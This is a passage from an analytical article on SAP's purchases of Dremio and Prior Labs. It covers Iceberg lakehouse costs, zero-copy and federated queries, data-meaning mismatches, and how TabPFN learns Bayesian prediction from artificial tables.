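SAP expects Dremio to "vastly improve the economics" of analytics because the platform adds computing power when demand rises and releases it afterwards. SAP gave no figures in its announcement. Dremio calls the results of automatic Reflections on its internal lakehouse "transformative", but the company ran that test itself, on its own queries.

*Research on the efficiency of data loading and storage in Data Lakehouse* (2026), a study by outside researchers, used Spark to load the same weather records into three open table formats: Iceberg, Delta Lake and Apache Hudi. The largest dataset took 389 seconds to load with Iceberg, 285 with Delta Lake and 737 with Hudi. The results could be different with Dremio's engine.

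Iceberg does much worse with many small writes. Oh and colleagues had a program add small batches of sales records to an Iceberg table on S3, one after another. It made 87 additions a minute, and each created four files, one with data and three with metadata. At that rate, it would make about 125,000 additions and 500,000 files in a day. If it saved up the same records and wrote them together, four files could be enough.

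Some of the delay in this test probably came from the distance between the program, in Wisconsin, and the storage, in Ohio. Running more programs at once would help less than expected, because they would all have to replace the same entry in the catalog. When several tried at once, all but one would have to try again.

Dremio merges small files automatically, but each addition still has to go through all the steps. Companies can also create fewer files by writing data less often, but if the retailer writes its sales once an hour, its data can be an hour old. Version 4 of Iceberg, which is still in development, replaces the manifest list with a root manifest that can name data files directly, so a small addition might need one fewer file.

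A more radical solution is to keep all the metadata in a database, as a newer format called DuckLake does. That avoids the small files, but the metadata can grow very large in tables with many columns. Oh and colleagues found that for a table with 100,000 data files, DuckLake's metadata grew from 0.15 GB with 10 columns to 109 GB with 10,000. They propose a compromise called Raven, which keeps the list of files in a database and the bulky statistics in Iceberg's own files. With Raven, the same program made 140 additions a minute.

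Iceberg also cannot change two tables in a single step, because each table has its own entry in the catalog. If the retailer keeps orders in one table and the items ordered in another, a query that runs between the two updates may return an order with no items. A transactional database can make both updates at once, and SAP plans to keep using HANA Cloud for transactions alongside the Iceberg tables.

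## Can SAP and other data be joined without moving either?

Joining SAP data with other data still requires moving some of it. SAP's programs keep invoices and orders in a database with its own storage format, so someone has to copy and convert the records before they can appear in an Iceberg table. After that, several engines can read the same files without making more copies. Federated queries avoid the stored copy, but they send rows across the network every time they run.

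SAP wants to join the data because it believes that scattered data hold business AI back. The evidence for that belief is weaker than SAP suggests.

### Why company AI projects stall

When SAP announced the Dremio deal, its technology chief, Herzig, said business AI "stalls because the data isn't ready for AI agents", not because the models are too weak. The announcement cited no survey, but SAP had cited one in February 2025 when it introduced Business Data Cloud. Of 1,200 business and technology leaders worldwide, 55% named poor data quality as their biggest challenge. Nearly half said difficulty harmonizing data across systems was a key reason innovation stalls.

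These answers show that leaders worry about their data, but not how many AI projects failed or why. They also don't compare data with models, whereas Herzig's claim does.

In a newer survey, which measured results instead of obstacles, 80% of respondents told the consultancy McKinsey that AI had made individuals more productive, and 50% said it helped them make better decisions (Tredger, 2026, *SAP beefs up Business AI Platform and Joule to drive agentic AI*). Florian Kunzke, SAP's global director of AI strategy, told Tredger that SAP wants to close the gap between AI's effects on individuals and its effects on whole organizations.

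Poor data is one of several possible explanations for the gap. Suppose an employee uses AI to write payment reminders in two minutes instead of ten.

- Data: the AI cannot see that a customer paid yesterday, so some reminders are wrong.
- Workflow: the employee saves eight minutes per reminder, but the company sends no more reminders than before and employs as many people.
- Skills: the employee doesn't know which drafts to trust, and soon stops using the tool.
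- Unreliable models: the AI has the right records and still gets some amounts wrong, so a colleague has to check every draft.

McKinsey's figures do not show which of these explanations is right. Kunzke also said that employees' unapproved use of AI, security threats and immature digital infrastructure affect adoption.

The customer accounts that SAP (2026) presented at its SAP Connect conference on October 6 are also mixed evidence. Nestlé said that its new SAP system, which covers 140 countries, is giving it consistent processes and trusted data, and that an AI assistant can use these to prioritize debt collection. This supports the premise, although Nestlé is getting its data ready by moving onto a common system rather than leaving them where they are. Maschinenfabrik Reinhausen, a German manufacturer, said that employees can now get information in seconds by asking in ordinary language,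 instead of spending up to an hour on manual work. Its data were apparently good enough already, but it had lacked an easy way to query them.

Agent failures may also have no single main cause. If an agent has the right data for 80% of its tasks, and its model handles 80% of those correctly, it succeeds at 64% of all its tasks. Either perfect data or a perfect model would raise that to 80%.

Herzig's claim is harder to accept as stated because SAP argued the same day, in its case for Prior Labs, that language models understand tables poorly, which is a problem with the models. Both claims can be true only if data hold back some projects and models hold back others. That is probably so, but it is a weaker claim than the one SAP announced.

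Dremio would fix only some of the data problems. As longform.social points out, it does nothing about data that are outdated or come from unreliable sources. If a clerk enters the wrong due date, for example, Dremio will still deliver the wrong date.

### Three ways to combine data

SAP's second premise is that an open lakehouse can join SAP data with other data. SAP said that because Business Data Cloud will use Iceberg as its foundation, "no data movement or format conversion will be necessary". People use phrases like this for two quite different methods, both of which are alternatives to ordinary copying:

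| Method | What crosses the network | How fresh the answer is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copying | The whole table once, then every change | As fresh as the last copy |
| Sharing files in place | The parts of the files that a query needs | As fresh as the last write to the files |
| Federated query | The rows or totals that the source returns | Current, unless the engine uses a stored result |

Companies that sell the second method usually call it "zero-copy". The name is accurate in that nobody keeps a second set of files, but the data still travel from storage to the engine, possibly between cloud providers, and the customer may have to pay for the transfer.

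### How an SAP invoice gets into an Iceberg table

When an accountant posts an invoice in S/4HANA, the program writes it to SAP's HANA database, which holds it in memory in a layout of its own. Iceberg tables consist of files, usually in the Parquet format. An Iceberg engine can't read HANA's memory as if it were a set of Parquet files, so the invoice has to go through roughly these steps:

1. A program copies the existing invoices out of HANA once.
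2. It then collects new and changed invoices, either continuously or at intervals.
3. It converts the values and writes them to Parquet files.
4. It asks the catalog to make the new version of the table current.

The third step requires converting SAP's values as well as changing the file type. SAP's tables typically store a date as eight digits, such as 20260314, and a customer number as ten characters with zeros in front. They store yen amounts with two decimal places, although the yen has none, so 1,000 yen appears as 10.00. A program that copies the number and ignores the currency will understate the amount by a factor of 100.

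The invoice also reaches the analyst late. If the program collects changes every 15 minutes and takes five minutes to process them, the analyst may see data that are up to 20 minutes old. Collecting changes every minute would shorten the delay, but Oh and colleagues measured four files per write, and at that rate the table would gain 5,760 files a day instead of 384.

An agent that is about to block a customer's order for non-payment should therefore check the invoice in the original system first.

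EconoTimes' *Databricks says SAP customer produces analyses five times faster* reports Databricks' view that customers have typically built and maintained their own systems to copy data out of SAP, which can lose information about business processes. Business Data Cloud instead offers "data products", sets of tables that SAP prepares and keeps up to date. This may save customers a lot of work because they no longer have to build the copying system, but SAP's software still moves and converts the data.

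SAP's statement is closest to the truth for outside data already in Iceberg tables, since any Iceberg engine with permission can read them without converting them. It is nearly true for Delta Lake, a rival table format created by Databricks. Delta Lake also stores its data in Parquet files and differs mainly in how it records which files belong to a table, so software can often write a second set of records for Iceberg without changing the data files.

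### What a filter saves, and what still crosses the network

Much outside data will be in ordinary databases, which Dremio can reach with federated queries. Suppose a company has bought a competitor whose 200 million invoices are in an Oracle database. An analyst wants to know which overdue invoices belong to customers with an open complaint, and the complaints are in another vendor's program.

Dremio sends the condition "overdue" to Oracle, which finds 2 million overdue invoices. Oracle doesn't have the complaints, so it can't match the invoices to them and has to send all 2 million rows to Dremio. Dremio does the matching and returns perhaps a few thousand.

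If each row takes up 50 bytes, the filter cuts the transfer from 10 GB to 100 MB, but 2 million rows still move. If the connection delivers 50,000 rows a second, the wait falls from 67 minutes to 40 seconds.

The saving depends on the question. If the analyst wanted only the overdue total for each of 30,000 customers, Oracle could add up the invoices first and send 30,000 rows in under a second. But if Dremio could not translate the condition for Oracle, all 200 million rows might have to cross the network.

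Federation can move more data than copying if the query is run often. If 100 people or agents each run it once a day, Oracle sends 200 million rows a day, as many as in a complete copy of the table. A company that had already copied the table would need to send only new and changed invoices, perhaps 300,000 a day. Federation, which SAP presents as a way to avoid moving data, would move more than 600 times as much.

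Querying Oracle uses computing power that the accountants at the acquired company need for their daily work. Dremio could save the 2 million rows as a Reflection, one of its stored results, instead of querying Oracle each time, but a Reflection is a copy and can be out of date.

Federation therefore suits occasional queries and those that need the latest values. For queries that agents run all day, a company will usually be better off copying the data. Dremio supports both, which is a better reason to buy it than the promise that no data will move.

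### The same format can hide different meanings

Suppose the company now has its SAP invoices and customer complaints in two Iceberg tables. Any engine can read both tables, but it may not be able to match the complaints to the invoices.

SAP might know a customer as 0000104711, while the complaints program uses C-88213. A query that looks for equal customer numbers will return an empty list. The query raises no error, so an agent may conclude that no customer with an overdue invoice has complained. A worse case is when both systems use the number 104711 for different firms, because the query then returns a plausible list of the wrong customers.

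Definitions can differ as well. Suppose a customer signs a one-year contract for €120,000 on March 1 and pays €10,000 a month. At the end of June, the sales department's program may show revenue of €120,000, the full value of the contract, while the finance department's program shows €40,000 for the four months so far. Both figures are correct, but an agent that adds or compares them will get a meaningless result.

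Reltio is supposed to solve the first problem. When its software merges a firm's records, it keeps a list of the firm's number in each system, and a query can use that list to get from 0000104711 to C-88213. The software may fail to connect two records of one firm, or it may merge two firms with similar names, and an agent could then send one firm's reminder to the other. Matching customer records correctly would still not settle what "revenue" means.

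SAP Knowledge Graph is meant to help with that. A knowledge graph records things and the relationships between them, such as which customer an invoice belongs to, which order that customer placed and which plant the order came from. Techzine's *SAP launches the Autonomous Enterprise at Sapphire 2026* (2026) says SAP's contains the business entities, processes and relationships in a customer's SAP systems. In SAP's tables, the customer number is often in a column named KUNNR, short for the German *Kundennummer*. An agent that has never seen the table can use the graph to find out what the column means and which other table holds the customer's address.

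At SAP Connect, SAP said that the graph maps more than 7 million data fields. SAP has an advantage with these fields because it designed them and knows what they mean. It has no such knowledge of an outside company's database, or of columns that customers have added.

Software can find some of the meaning. In November 2025, SAP (2025) announced that HANA Cloud would generate knowledge graphs from a database's metadata, such as the names of its tables and columns, with release planned for early 2026. But metadata rarely show whether an amount includes refunds, so someone in the company who knows has to write it down.

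In May, SAP planned to use Dremio to connect all this. A catalog based on Polaris would become the foundation of the Knowledge Graph and give every engine the same meanings, relationships and access rights. Polaris on its own mainly tracks tables and permissions, so most of the business meaning would have to come from SAP and its customers.

### What Business Data Cloud could already do

SAP did not need Dremio to share data with other companies' platforms. It had been doing so since 2025, mostly without copies.

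SAP started with Databricks, and sells a version of the Databricks platform, called SAP Databricks, inside Business Data Cloud. Databricks says many customers used to copy SAP data to an outside platform, train models there and send the results back. SAP Databricks instead uses Delta Sharing, a protocol that lets one system give another temporary access to a table's files, and access works in both directions. In October 2025, SAP released a connection for customers who already had their own Databricks account. E3 Magazine says it takes a few clicks to set up.

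A similar connection to Snowflake became available to all customers on May 4, 2026, the day SAP announced the Dremio deal. It lets customers browse SAP's data products and query them in Snowflake, according to Snowflake's *SAP® BDC Zerocopy Connector (General availability)* (2026). A connection to Google's BigQuery followed on July 27. *Announcing general availability of SAP Business Data Cloud Connect for BigQuery* (Shah and Bungert, 2026) presents it as a way to avoid replication, which often fails to keep data fresh enough. The connection removes the delay between Business Data Cloud and BigQuery, but not the delay between the accountant's entry and Business Data Cloud.

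Some of the information needed to understand SAP data can be shared along with it. PulseAugur's *Databricks and SAP sync semantic metadata for AI-ready SAP data* summarizes a Databricks post about automatically passing readable column names, descriptions and the relationships between tables from Business Data Cloud to Databricks' catalog.

Truck-parts maker SAF-Holland combined more than 100 million records on customers, deliveries and materials in Business Data Cloud and SAP Databricks, without using Dremio. It uses machine learning to predict how reliable its customers' delivery schedules will be. Databricks says SAF-Holland now produces analyses five times faster than with traditional reporting, but EconoTimes notes that Databricks did not explain how this was measured.

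Dremio duplicates much of what SAP's and other companies' products already do. Databricks, Snowflake and BigQuery can all analyze SAP data alongside other data and work with Iceberg tables. SAP also already had federated queries, since HANA has included Smart Data Access, a feature for querying other databases, for more than a decade.

Dremio mainly gives SAP a single product of its own that combines federated queries, Iceberg tables, stored results and an open catalog. A customer without Databricks or Snowflake could get a lakehouse from SAP alone. SAP can also decide what to build next without depending on a partner that may be competing for the same customer.

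On October 27, less than four months after its purchase of Dremio closed, SAP announced that it would bring the full range of Databricks' data and AI features into Business Data Cloud. SAP has not replaced Databricks with Dremio, and it seems to expect many customers to keep Databricks, perhaps because they have already built so much on it. Keeping Databricks makes sense for those customers, but it limits how much business Dremio can win inside SAP's own platform.

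### What SAP had delivered by December 2026

At the TechEd conference for developers on October 27, SAP said that it "is expanding its lakehouse capabilities with Dremio" by adding support for Iceberg and Polaris, along with a query engine that "will enable" access to data without moving or copying them (SAP, 2026). The future tense suggests that customers could not yet use Dremio's engine as a built-in part of Business Data Cloud.

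Other statements from the same weeks make the work sound further along. Herzig told reporters that SAP's whole AI platform, including Business Data Cloud and the Knowledge Graph, was now generally available "with all its capabilities". Monitor's *SAP odpira vrata dvosmerni izmenjavi podatkov in umetni inteligenci* (2026), an article in a Slovenian computer magazine, reported on November 13 that SAP had used Dremio to make Oracle, SQL Server, PostgreSQL and MongoDB databases directly accessible. Dremio could query such databases long before SAP bought it. It is unclear when customers can do so from within Business Data Cloud, with SAP's definitions and access rights attached.

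| Part | Status in SAP's and its partners' announcements |
| --- | --- |
| Business Data Cloud and SAP Knowledge Graph | Available |
| Sharing with Databricks, Snowflake and BigQuery | Available |
| Dremio's query engine in Business Data Cloud | Announced, with its benefits in the future tense |
| More outside data in the Knowledge Graph | Planned |
| Ontology Manager | Planned |
| SAP Application Data Foundation | Announced without a release date |

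The last two matter for the problems of meaning and copying. Customers are to use Ontology Manager to define how SAP's data relates to other data, so a company could record there which of its two revenue figures an agent should use. Application Data Foundation is supposed to open SAP's application data to whichever engine a customer chooses. Monitor reports that SAP is also opening modern cloud analysis to customers who still run ECC, the predecessor of S/4HANA, on their own machines. They could combine years of orders with outside data to forecast demand, and keep that work when they move to the cloud.

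The order of delivery is awkward for SAP's argument. SAP's own data already have a detailed map of what they mean. Agents need the most help with outside data, but SAP had not yet delivered the built-in Dremio engine or the tools for defining what those data mean. The gains customers reported in October, such as Reinhausen's faster answers, therefore provide evidence for SAP's existing products but almost none about Dremio.

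## How TabPFN predicts from a table without being trained on it

TabPFN can predict from a new table because its developers trained it on millions of artificial ones. It processes the rows with known outcomes, such as paid invoices, together with the new rows and returns a probability for each new one.

### Fitting a model to each table

Most companies that predict from tables use gradient-boosted trees. Suppose a company wants to predict how many days late each invoice will be. The gradient-boosting program starts by predicting the average, say six days, for every invoice. It then builds a small decision tree, a set of yes-or-no questions such as whether the amount is above €10,000 and whether the customer paid its last invoice late. The tree sorts the invoices into groups and corrects the prediction for each group. Each new tree corrects the errors left by the previous ones, and the program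 often builds hundreds of them.

Someone has to choose how many trees to build, how many questions each can contain and how much of each correction to apply. A model with too few trees misses patterns, while one with too many fits random noise in the data. People usually try many settings and test each one on rows left out of the fitting. Trying 200 settings with five ways of splitting the data means fitting 1,000 models. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025), the *Nature* paper on TabPFN, allowed competing methods up to four hours of tuning per dataset.

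The trained model works for only one table and one outcome. The company has to train another model to predict which customers will leave, and it has to refit the payment model when customers' habits change. But once trained, the payment model no longer needs the old invoices, and it makes predictions almost instantly.

### The late-invoice calculation

TabPFN replaces this fitting with an approximation to a calculation from Bayesian statistics. Suppose large invoices follow one of two rules. Customers pay them late with probability 0.8 under rule A and 0.5 under rule B. The company starts out thinking the rules are equally likely. It then checks four large invoices and finds that customers paid the first three late and the fourth on time.

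| | Rule A | Rule B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability before checking | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of three late, then one on time | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.1024 | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625 |
| Probability after checking | 0.1024 / 0.1649 = 0.62 | 0.0625 / 0.1649 = 0.38 |

The 0.1649 is the sum of the two chances. The next large invoice will be late with probability 0.62 × 0.8 + 0.38 × 0.5 = 0.69. Simple counting would give 0.75, and relying on the more likely rule alone would give 0.8. The Bayesian answer is lower than both because four invoices are too few to exclude rule B.

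Statisticians call this answer the posterior predictive distribution and write it p(y | x, D). Here D is the set of rows with known outcomes, x is the new row and y is a possible outcome for it. The general formula is:

p(y | x, D) = the sum, over all rules r, of p(y | x, r) × p(r | D)

The last factor, p(r | D), is the probability of a rule given the known outcomes, such as the 0.62 for rule A. The rules' probabilities before considering those outcomes make up the prior.

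Real tables could follow any of a vast range of rules, involving any combination of columns. The sum then becomes an integral that usually has no exact solution. Statisticians can approximate it by sampling many rules, but they have to start again for each table, and the sampling can be very slow.

### Learning the calculation from artificial tables

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, showed that a neural network can learn to produce the answer directly. They called it a prior-data fitted network (PFN), because they fitted it to data drawn from a prior. The method needs only a program that can generate tables. Training repeats these steps:

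1. The program draws a rule at random from the prior.
2. It uses the rule to generate a table, including the outcomes.
3. It hides the outcomes of some rows.
4. From the rest of the table, the network gives a probability q(y | x, D) for each possible value of a hidden outcome.
5. The training software calculates the loss, −log q(y | x, D), for the true outcome and adjusts the network's parameters slightly to reduce it.

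The loss is 0.11 if the network gave the true outcome a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it gave 0.1. The network is trained to minimize the expected loss over all the tables the prior can produce.

To see why this leads to Bayesian predictions, suppose the program generates a million tables of five large invoices, half under rule A and half under rule B. In about 82,450 tables, the first three invoices are late and the fourth is on time. About 51,200 of these come from rule A and 31,250 from rule B. The fifth invoice is late in about 56,585 of the 82,450 tables, or 69%.

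The first four invoices are the same in all 82,450 tables, so the network has to give the same probability for the fifth in each. If it gives 0.8, its average loss is 0.658. With 0.75 the loss is 0.632, and with 0.69 it is 0.622, the lowest possible. Because 0.69 is also the Bayesian answer, the network can learn to give it by minimizing loss, without using the formula for Bayes' rule.

Müller and colleagues prove this for any prior. For a given new row and set of known outcomes, the expected loss has two parts:

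expected loss = entropy of p + KL divergence between p and q

The entropy is the uncertainty that remains even with perfect probabilities. It is 0.622 in the example, and the network cannot change it. The KL divergence is the extra loss from using q instead of p. It is never negative and is zero only when q equals p, so reducing the loss brings q closer to p.

The proof applies to a network that minimizes the loss exactly, which a real network of limited size and training may not do. The loss is also an average over the prior, so a network can do badly on rare kinds of tables without raising the loss much.

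Müller and colleagues therefore tested a PFN on Gaussian processes, a family of random curves for which the exact answer is easy to calculate. The network's averages and confidence intervals were nearly identical to the exact ones. *Universal priors* (2026) describes a similar test on another statistical problem, with a set of possible distributions small enough that the exact answer could be calculated. The transformer's answer was very close to the exact one.

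For inputs longer than those in training, *Universal priors* finds that the transformer follows a modified Bayes' rule that weights the data differently. This could matter for TabPFN because Hollmann and colleagues trained the 2025 version on tables with at most 2,048 known outcomes but recommended it for up to 10,000 rows. For tables larger than those in training, the theory gives less assurance that TabPFN's probabilities are Bayesian.

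### Artificial tables from random causal graphs

TabPFN's prior is a program that generates tables from random causal graphs. A graph consists of nodes with arrows between them, and the program calculates each node's value from the nodes that point to it, plus some random noise. Suppose it generates a graph with five nodes:

- Node 1 affects nodes 2 and 3.
- Nodes 3 and 4 affect node 5.

For each row, the program puts random numbers into nodes 1 and 4, which have no causes, and calculates the others in order. It might then use nodes 2, 4 and 5 as the columns and node 3 as the outcome, leaving node 1 out of the table.

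The nodes have no names, but a real table could have the same structure. Node 1 could be a customer's shortage of cash, which leads to smaller orders (node 2) and late payment (node 3). The late fee (node 5) would depend on the delay and the invoice amount (node 4). Order size helps predict the delay because both depend on cash. The invoice amount helps only alongside the fee, because the same fee on a smaller invoice implies a longer delay. A real company would have to leave out the fee, since it learns the fee only after the customer pays late. Training on many such tables exposes a network to columns that are causes of the outcome, effects of it, or neither.

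In the 2025 version, the connections between nodes include small neural networks, decision trees and functions that turn numbers into categories. The program also distorts some columns, rounds others to a few values, and deletes some cells so that TabPFN learns to handle missing data. Some columns come from parts of the graph with no link to the outcome, so they don't help predict it.

Hollmann and colleagues generated about 130 million tables this way. Artificial tables avoid privacy and copyright problems, and they cannot accidentally include the real tables that researchers later use to test the model.

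Real tables still influence the result, because developers use them to choose the generator's settings. According to its paper *TabPFN-2.5* (2025), Prior Labs trained about 100 models with different settings for version 2.5 and tested them on its own collection of data. It then used the previous TabPFN to predict how well 10,000 other combinations of settings would do.

### How information moves through the table

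TabPFN is a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models. A transformer represents each piece of its input as a list of numbers, called a vector. It repeatedly updates each vector through attention, which takes a weighted average of the other vectors, with larger weights for the more relevant ones.

In the 2025 version, each piece is a cell or a pair of cells from the same row. Each of the 12 layers applies attention in two directions:

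- Across columns, each cell receives information from the other cells in its row. The cell for an old invoice's amount can take in the customer's payment terms and whether the customer paid late.
- Across rows, each cell receives information from cells in the same column. The cell for a new invoice of €48,000 can draw on old invoices with similar amounts, whose cells now also contain information about what happened.

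Because the steps alternate, later layers can use combinations, such as large invoices to new customers in December. At the end, the network converts the vector for the new row's missing outcome into probabilities. If the outcome is a number, such as days late, the network gives a probability for each of many small ranges. It can predict a 60% chance of payment on time and a 40% chance of payment 30 days late, instead of a misleading average of 12 days.

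Rows and columns in a table usually have no meaningful order. The order of the rows does not affect the network's results, but the order of the columns can affect them slightly. TabPFN therefore averages several predictions, usually eight in later versions, made with the columns shuffled and the data prepared in different ways.

New rows can receive information only from rows with known outcomes, because p(y | x, D) is defined for a single new row. If new rows could influence each other, an invoice's risk score could change depending on which other invoices were scored with it. New rows also don't affect the vectors of the old ones, so the software can calculate those vectors once and cache them. With 10,000 old rows and 10 columns, Hollmann and colleagues found that the cache cut prediction time from 32 seconds to 0.1 seconds on an ordinary processor.

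The restriction also has a drawback. The network cannot compare this month's invoices with each other, so it cannot detect when they are all unusually large, which might be a sign that business has changed.

### From a thousand rows to a million

| Version | Published | Rows | Columns | Parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | July 2022 | 1,000 | 100 | 26 million |
| 2 | January 2025 | 10,000 | 500 | 7 or 11 million |
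| 2.5 | November 2025 | 50,000, later 100,000 | 2,000 | 11 or 10 million |
| 2.6 | April 2026 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 11 or 13 million |
| 3 | May 2026 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 53 or 58 million |
| 3.5 | September 2026 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 220 million |

Where the table gives two parameter counts, the first is for predicting categories, such as late or on time, and the second is for predicting numbers. The row and column limits are the largest sizes that the developers recommend or have tested for each version. From version 3 on, an input table usually cannot reach both limits at once.

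*TabPFN* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first version of the model, which used one vector per row. It could predict only categories, and only from numerical columns without missing values. Half its training tables came from causal graphs and half from random neural networks, and the prior favored simple explanations. Version 2, published in *Nature*, used separate vectors for cells or pairs of cells. It could also predict numbers and handle categorical columns, missing values and outliers.

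TabPFN version 2.5 was deeper than version 2, with 18 or 24 layers, but combined columns in groups of three, which reduced the number of vectors. It ran up to 2.3 times as fast. Prior Labs also offered a variant with extra training on 43 real tables. For larger tables, Prior Labs' *Introducing Scaling Mode for TabPFN* describes a wrapper around version 2.5 that the company tested with up to 10 million rows. Version 2.6, current when SAP announced the purchase, kept the same architecture and improved accuracy, according to Prior Labs' *Models*. That page lists a limit of 100,000 rows, but the company's description accompanying the 2.6 download says it had not tested the model above 50,000.

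Prior Labs released version 3 of TabPFN on May 12, eight days after SAP's announcement. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) explains that alternating attention takes too much computation for very large tables. Version 2.5 divides a table with 100,000 rows and 300 columns into 100 groups of columns. Comparing every row with every other takes 10 billion comparisons per group, or a trillion in each layer.

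Version 3 avoids this by working in three stages, the first two adapted from TabICL, another research group's table model:

1. It summarizes each column's values with 128 vectors and uses them to update the column's cells, so it does not have to compare every pair of rows.
2. It combines the cells of each row into a single vector.
3. It applies attention across these row vectors, from old rows to new ones.

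The third stage needs about 10 billion comparisons per layer in the example, regardless of how many columns the table has. Prior Labs says version 3 is up to 20 times as fast as version 2.5. Version 3 also saves memory by processing rows in batches during the first two stages.

Version 3 predicts a category by taking a weighted average of known outcomes. If it gives three old invoices weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and customers paid the first and third late, the probability of late payment is 0.7. In practice it spreads the weights over all the old rows. The method also allows up to 160 categories, instead of the usual 10.

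The network has to compress each row into one vector before it compares rows, so it may lose details that matter in a table with many rows and many columns. Prior Labs acknowledges this drawback and validated version 3 on a million rows with only 200 columns, or 100,000 rows with 2,000 columns.

Version 3.5, the latest, keeps the three stages but doubles the length of the row vectors. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) also describes two new ways of encoding numbers. One captures small differences between values, and the other records where a value ranks in its column. If most invoices are between €500 and €5,000 but a few are for €50 million, the typical invoices look almost identical on an ordinary scale. On a rank scale from 0 to 1, the median invoice is always at 0.5, and a quarter of invoices are below 0.25.

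A single network now predicts both categories and numbers. It takes up to twice as long as version 3 on tables with many rows, but is equally fast at predicting one new row from a cache. A smaller variant called Fast loses some accuracy but is up to three times as fast as version 3.

Prior Labs writes that TabPFN version 3.5 can handle a million rows and 6,000 columns at the same time, or 6 billion cells. The company's online service accepts at most 500 million cells, so a table with a million rows can have only 500 columns there.

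### What Thinking mode spends time on

Versions 3 and 3.5 have a Thinking mode that uses extra computation to improve predictions. The name suggests the written reasoning of a language model, but Prior Labs says the mode uses no language model, no other real data and no model besides TabPFN. (Version 2.5 also added 64 "thinking" rows to each table, which give the network more room for calculation and are unrelated.)

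Most of the extra work takes place before the first prediction. When a company uploads its known outcomes, Prior Labs says its software "runs an optimization over the training set". The company chooses what to optimize and sets a time limit of between five minutes and 16 hours, according to Prior Labs' *Thinking mode*. It can then reuse the result, for example by optimizing once a week and scoring new invoices every day.

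If customers pay 5% of invoices late, a model that always predicts "on time" is 95% accurate but never identifies a late invoice. The company could choose to optimize balanced accuracy instead, which gives the late and on-time groups equal weight. Thinking mode then uses validation data (known outcomes it sets aside for checking) to decide how high the probability of late payment must be before it labels an invoice "late", and this threshold could be well below 50%.

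Prior Labs keeps the rest of the method secret. *What is TabPFN's Thinking mode?*, in the newsletter Mindful Modeler, guesses that the software tries many options and keeps those that do best on validation data. The options might include creating new columns, selecting the most useful old rows or combining several versions of TabPFN's predictions. This guess fits the time limits, the choice of measure and the founders' background in AutoML.

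Mindful Modeler also doubts that Thinking mode adjusts TabPFN's parameters, because standard training methods cannot directly optimize measures such as accuracy. That argument is weaker, because software could adjust the parameters using the ordinary loss and use accuracy only to choose among the results.

Thinking mode is slower, which takes away part of TabPFN's appeal. It can spend minutes or hours on each table, as software does when tuning tree-based models. SAP's claim that TabPFN instantly matches four hours of AutoML applies to the ordinary mode. In one example from Prior Labs, Thinking mode took about 20 minutes on one dataset and three to ten minutes on another. Lower time limits led to the same solution on both datasets, so more time does not always help.

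SAP customers may also have trouble getting Thinking mode. Prior Labs lists SAP AI Core as one place where companies can use it, but its documentation says the mode is available only through Prior Labs' own online service.

### Keeping the old rows

TabPFN needs the old invoices, or a cache made from them, for every prediction, whereas a tree model can discard them after fitting. A company with no past outcomes cannot use TabPFN this way.

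The same property makes TabPFN easy to update. If customers start paying later during a recession, the company can replace last year's invoices with this month's and get new predictions without retuning anything, though it has to rebuild the cache.

Memory use also grows with the table. Version 2 needed a little under 1,000 bytes per cell, so a table with 10,000 rows and 500 columns could take up nearly 5 GB. For a million rows, version 3 needs a cache of about 7 GB for each of the eight predictions it averages, or about 56 GB in total. The number of columns no longer affects memory use much, but version 3 still needs far more memory than a typical tree model.

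Computing time grows faster than memory use. For large tables, four times as many rows take about 16 times as long. Version 3 took 107 seconds for one pass over a million rows on an H100, a powerful data-center chip, so eight passes would take about 14 minutes. That is faster than hours of tuning, but a company that wants to add each new payment immediately could not rebuild the cache every time.

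Individual predictions are slower too. With 10,000 old rows and 10 columns, version 2 took 0.2 seconds to predict one new row, while the tree method CatBoost took 0.0002 seconds. With a cache, version 3 takes 0.1 to 3 milliseconds per row on an H100 chip when it predicts 100 rows at a time. This is fast enough for most business uses, but the company still has to pay for the chip.

To avoid these drawbacks, Prior Labs offers distillation, which trains a small neural network or set of trees to imitate TabPFN on one table. Prior Labs says the small model keeps most of TabPFN's accuracy. It is fast and does not need the old rows, but the company using it has to train a new one when the data change, as with ordinary trees.

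### When the prior does not fit

The Bayesian argument shows that TabPFN's predictions are close to the best possible for tables like those in its prior, but a company's tables may be different. Suppose customers actually pay large invoices late with probability 0.95, but the prior contains only rules A and B. After 1,000 invoices, rule A will be almost certain, but the prediction will still be only 0.8, and more data won't correct it.

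TabPFN's prior covers far more rules, so its errors should usually be much smaller, but the prior still has gaps. Prior Labs found that version 2.5 handled slower waves well but did badly on rapidly oscillating patterns. For version 3, the company added more of these patterns to the prior, along with tables that change over time and tables whose new rows fall outside the range of the old ones. Tree methods do poorly on the last kind. If no customer has paid more than 60 days late, most tree methods will not predict 90 days.

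TabPFN's theory also assumes that rows are independent of each other, according to *TabClustPFN* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Business records often break this assumption. In the late-invoice calculation, four invoices from four customers are four separate pieces of evidence. If all four came from one customer with a cash problem, they would be much weaker evidence about other customers, and 0.69 could be too high.

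Prior Labs trained version 3.5 on artificial tables whose new rows belong to a different group from the old ones, such as a different country. In Thinking mode, a company can also specify which column identifies the customer or the date. These changes narrowed the gap, but Prior Labs reports that in one benchmark, carefully tuned conventional neural networks still did best on grouped data, data ordered in time and very large tables.

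The basic prior lacks some kinds of information. For example, the artificial tables for version 2 contain no written text. *MultiModalPFN* (Kim, Song and Kim, 2026) tested version 2 on clothing reviews, where most of the useful information was in the text. It did much worse than methods that used the text. Prior Labs has since added text processing, most fully in the commercial Plus models.

A company cannot easily tell in advance whether its data fit TabPFN's prior, because Prior Labs describes the prior in general terms and, according to Mindful Modeler, the program that generates the tables is not open source. In practice, the company can test the fit by setting aside its most recent invoices, predicting them from the older ones and comparing the predictions with what customers did. If the model will score new customers, the test should also set aside all the invoices of some customers.

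## Why SAP bought a model maker when it already had a model

SAP introduced its own table model, SAP-RPT-1, six months before it agreed to buy Prior Labs. SAP's researchers had built the model on TabPFN's published architecture, changing that architecture to use the words in a table, which TabPFN largely ignored at the time. SAP could have had the existing TabPFN models for much less than €0.4 billion, so the price makes more sense as payment for the team that keeps improving them.

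### What the words in a table add

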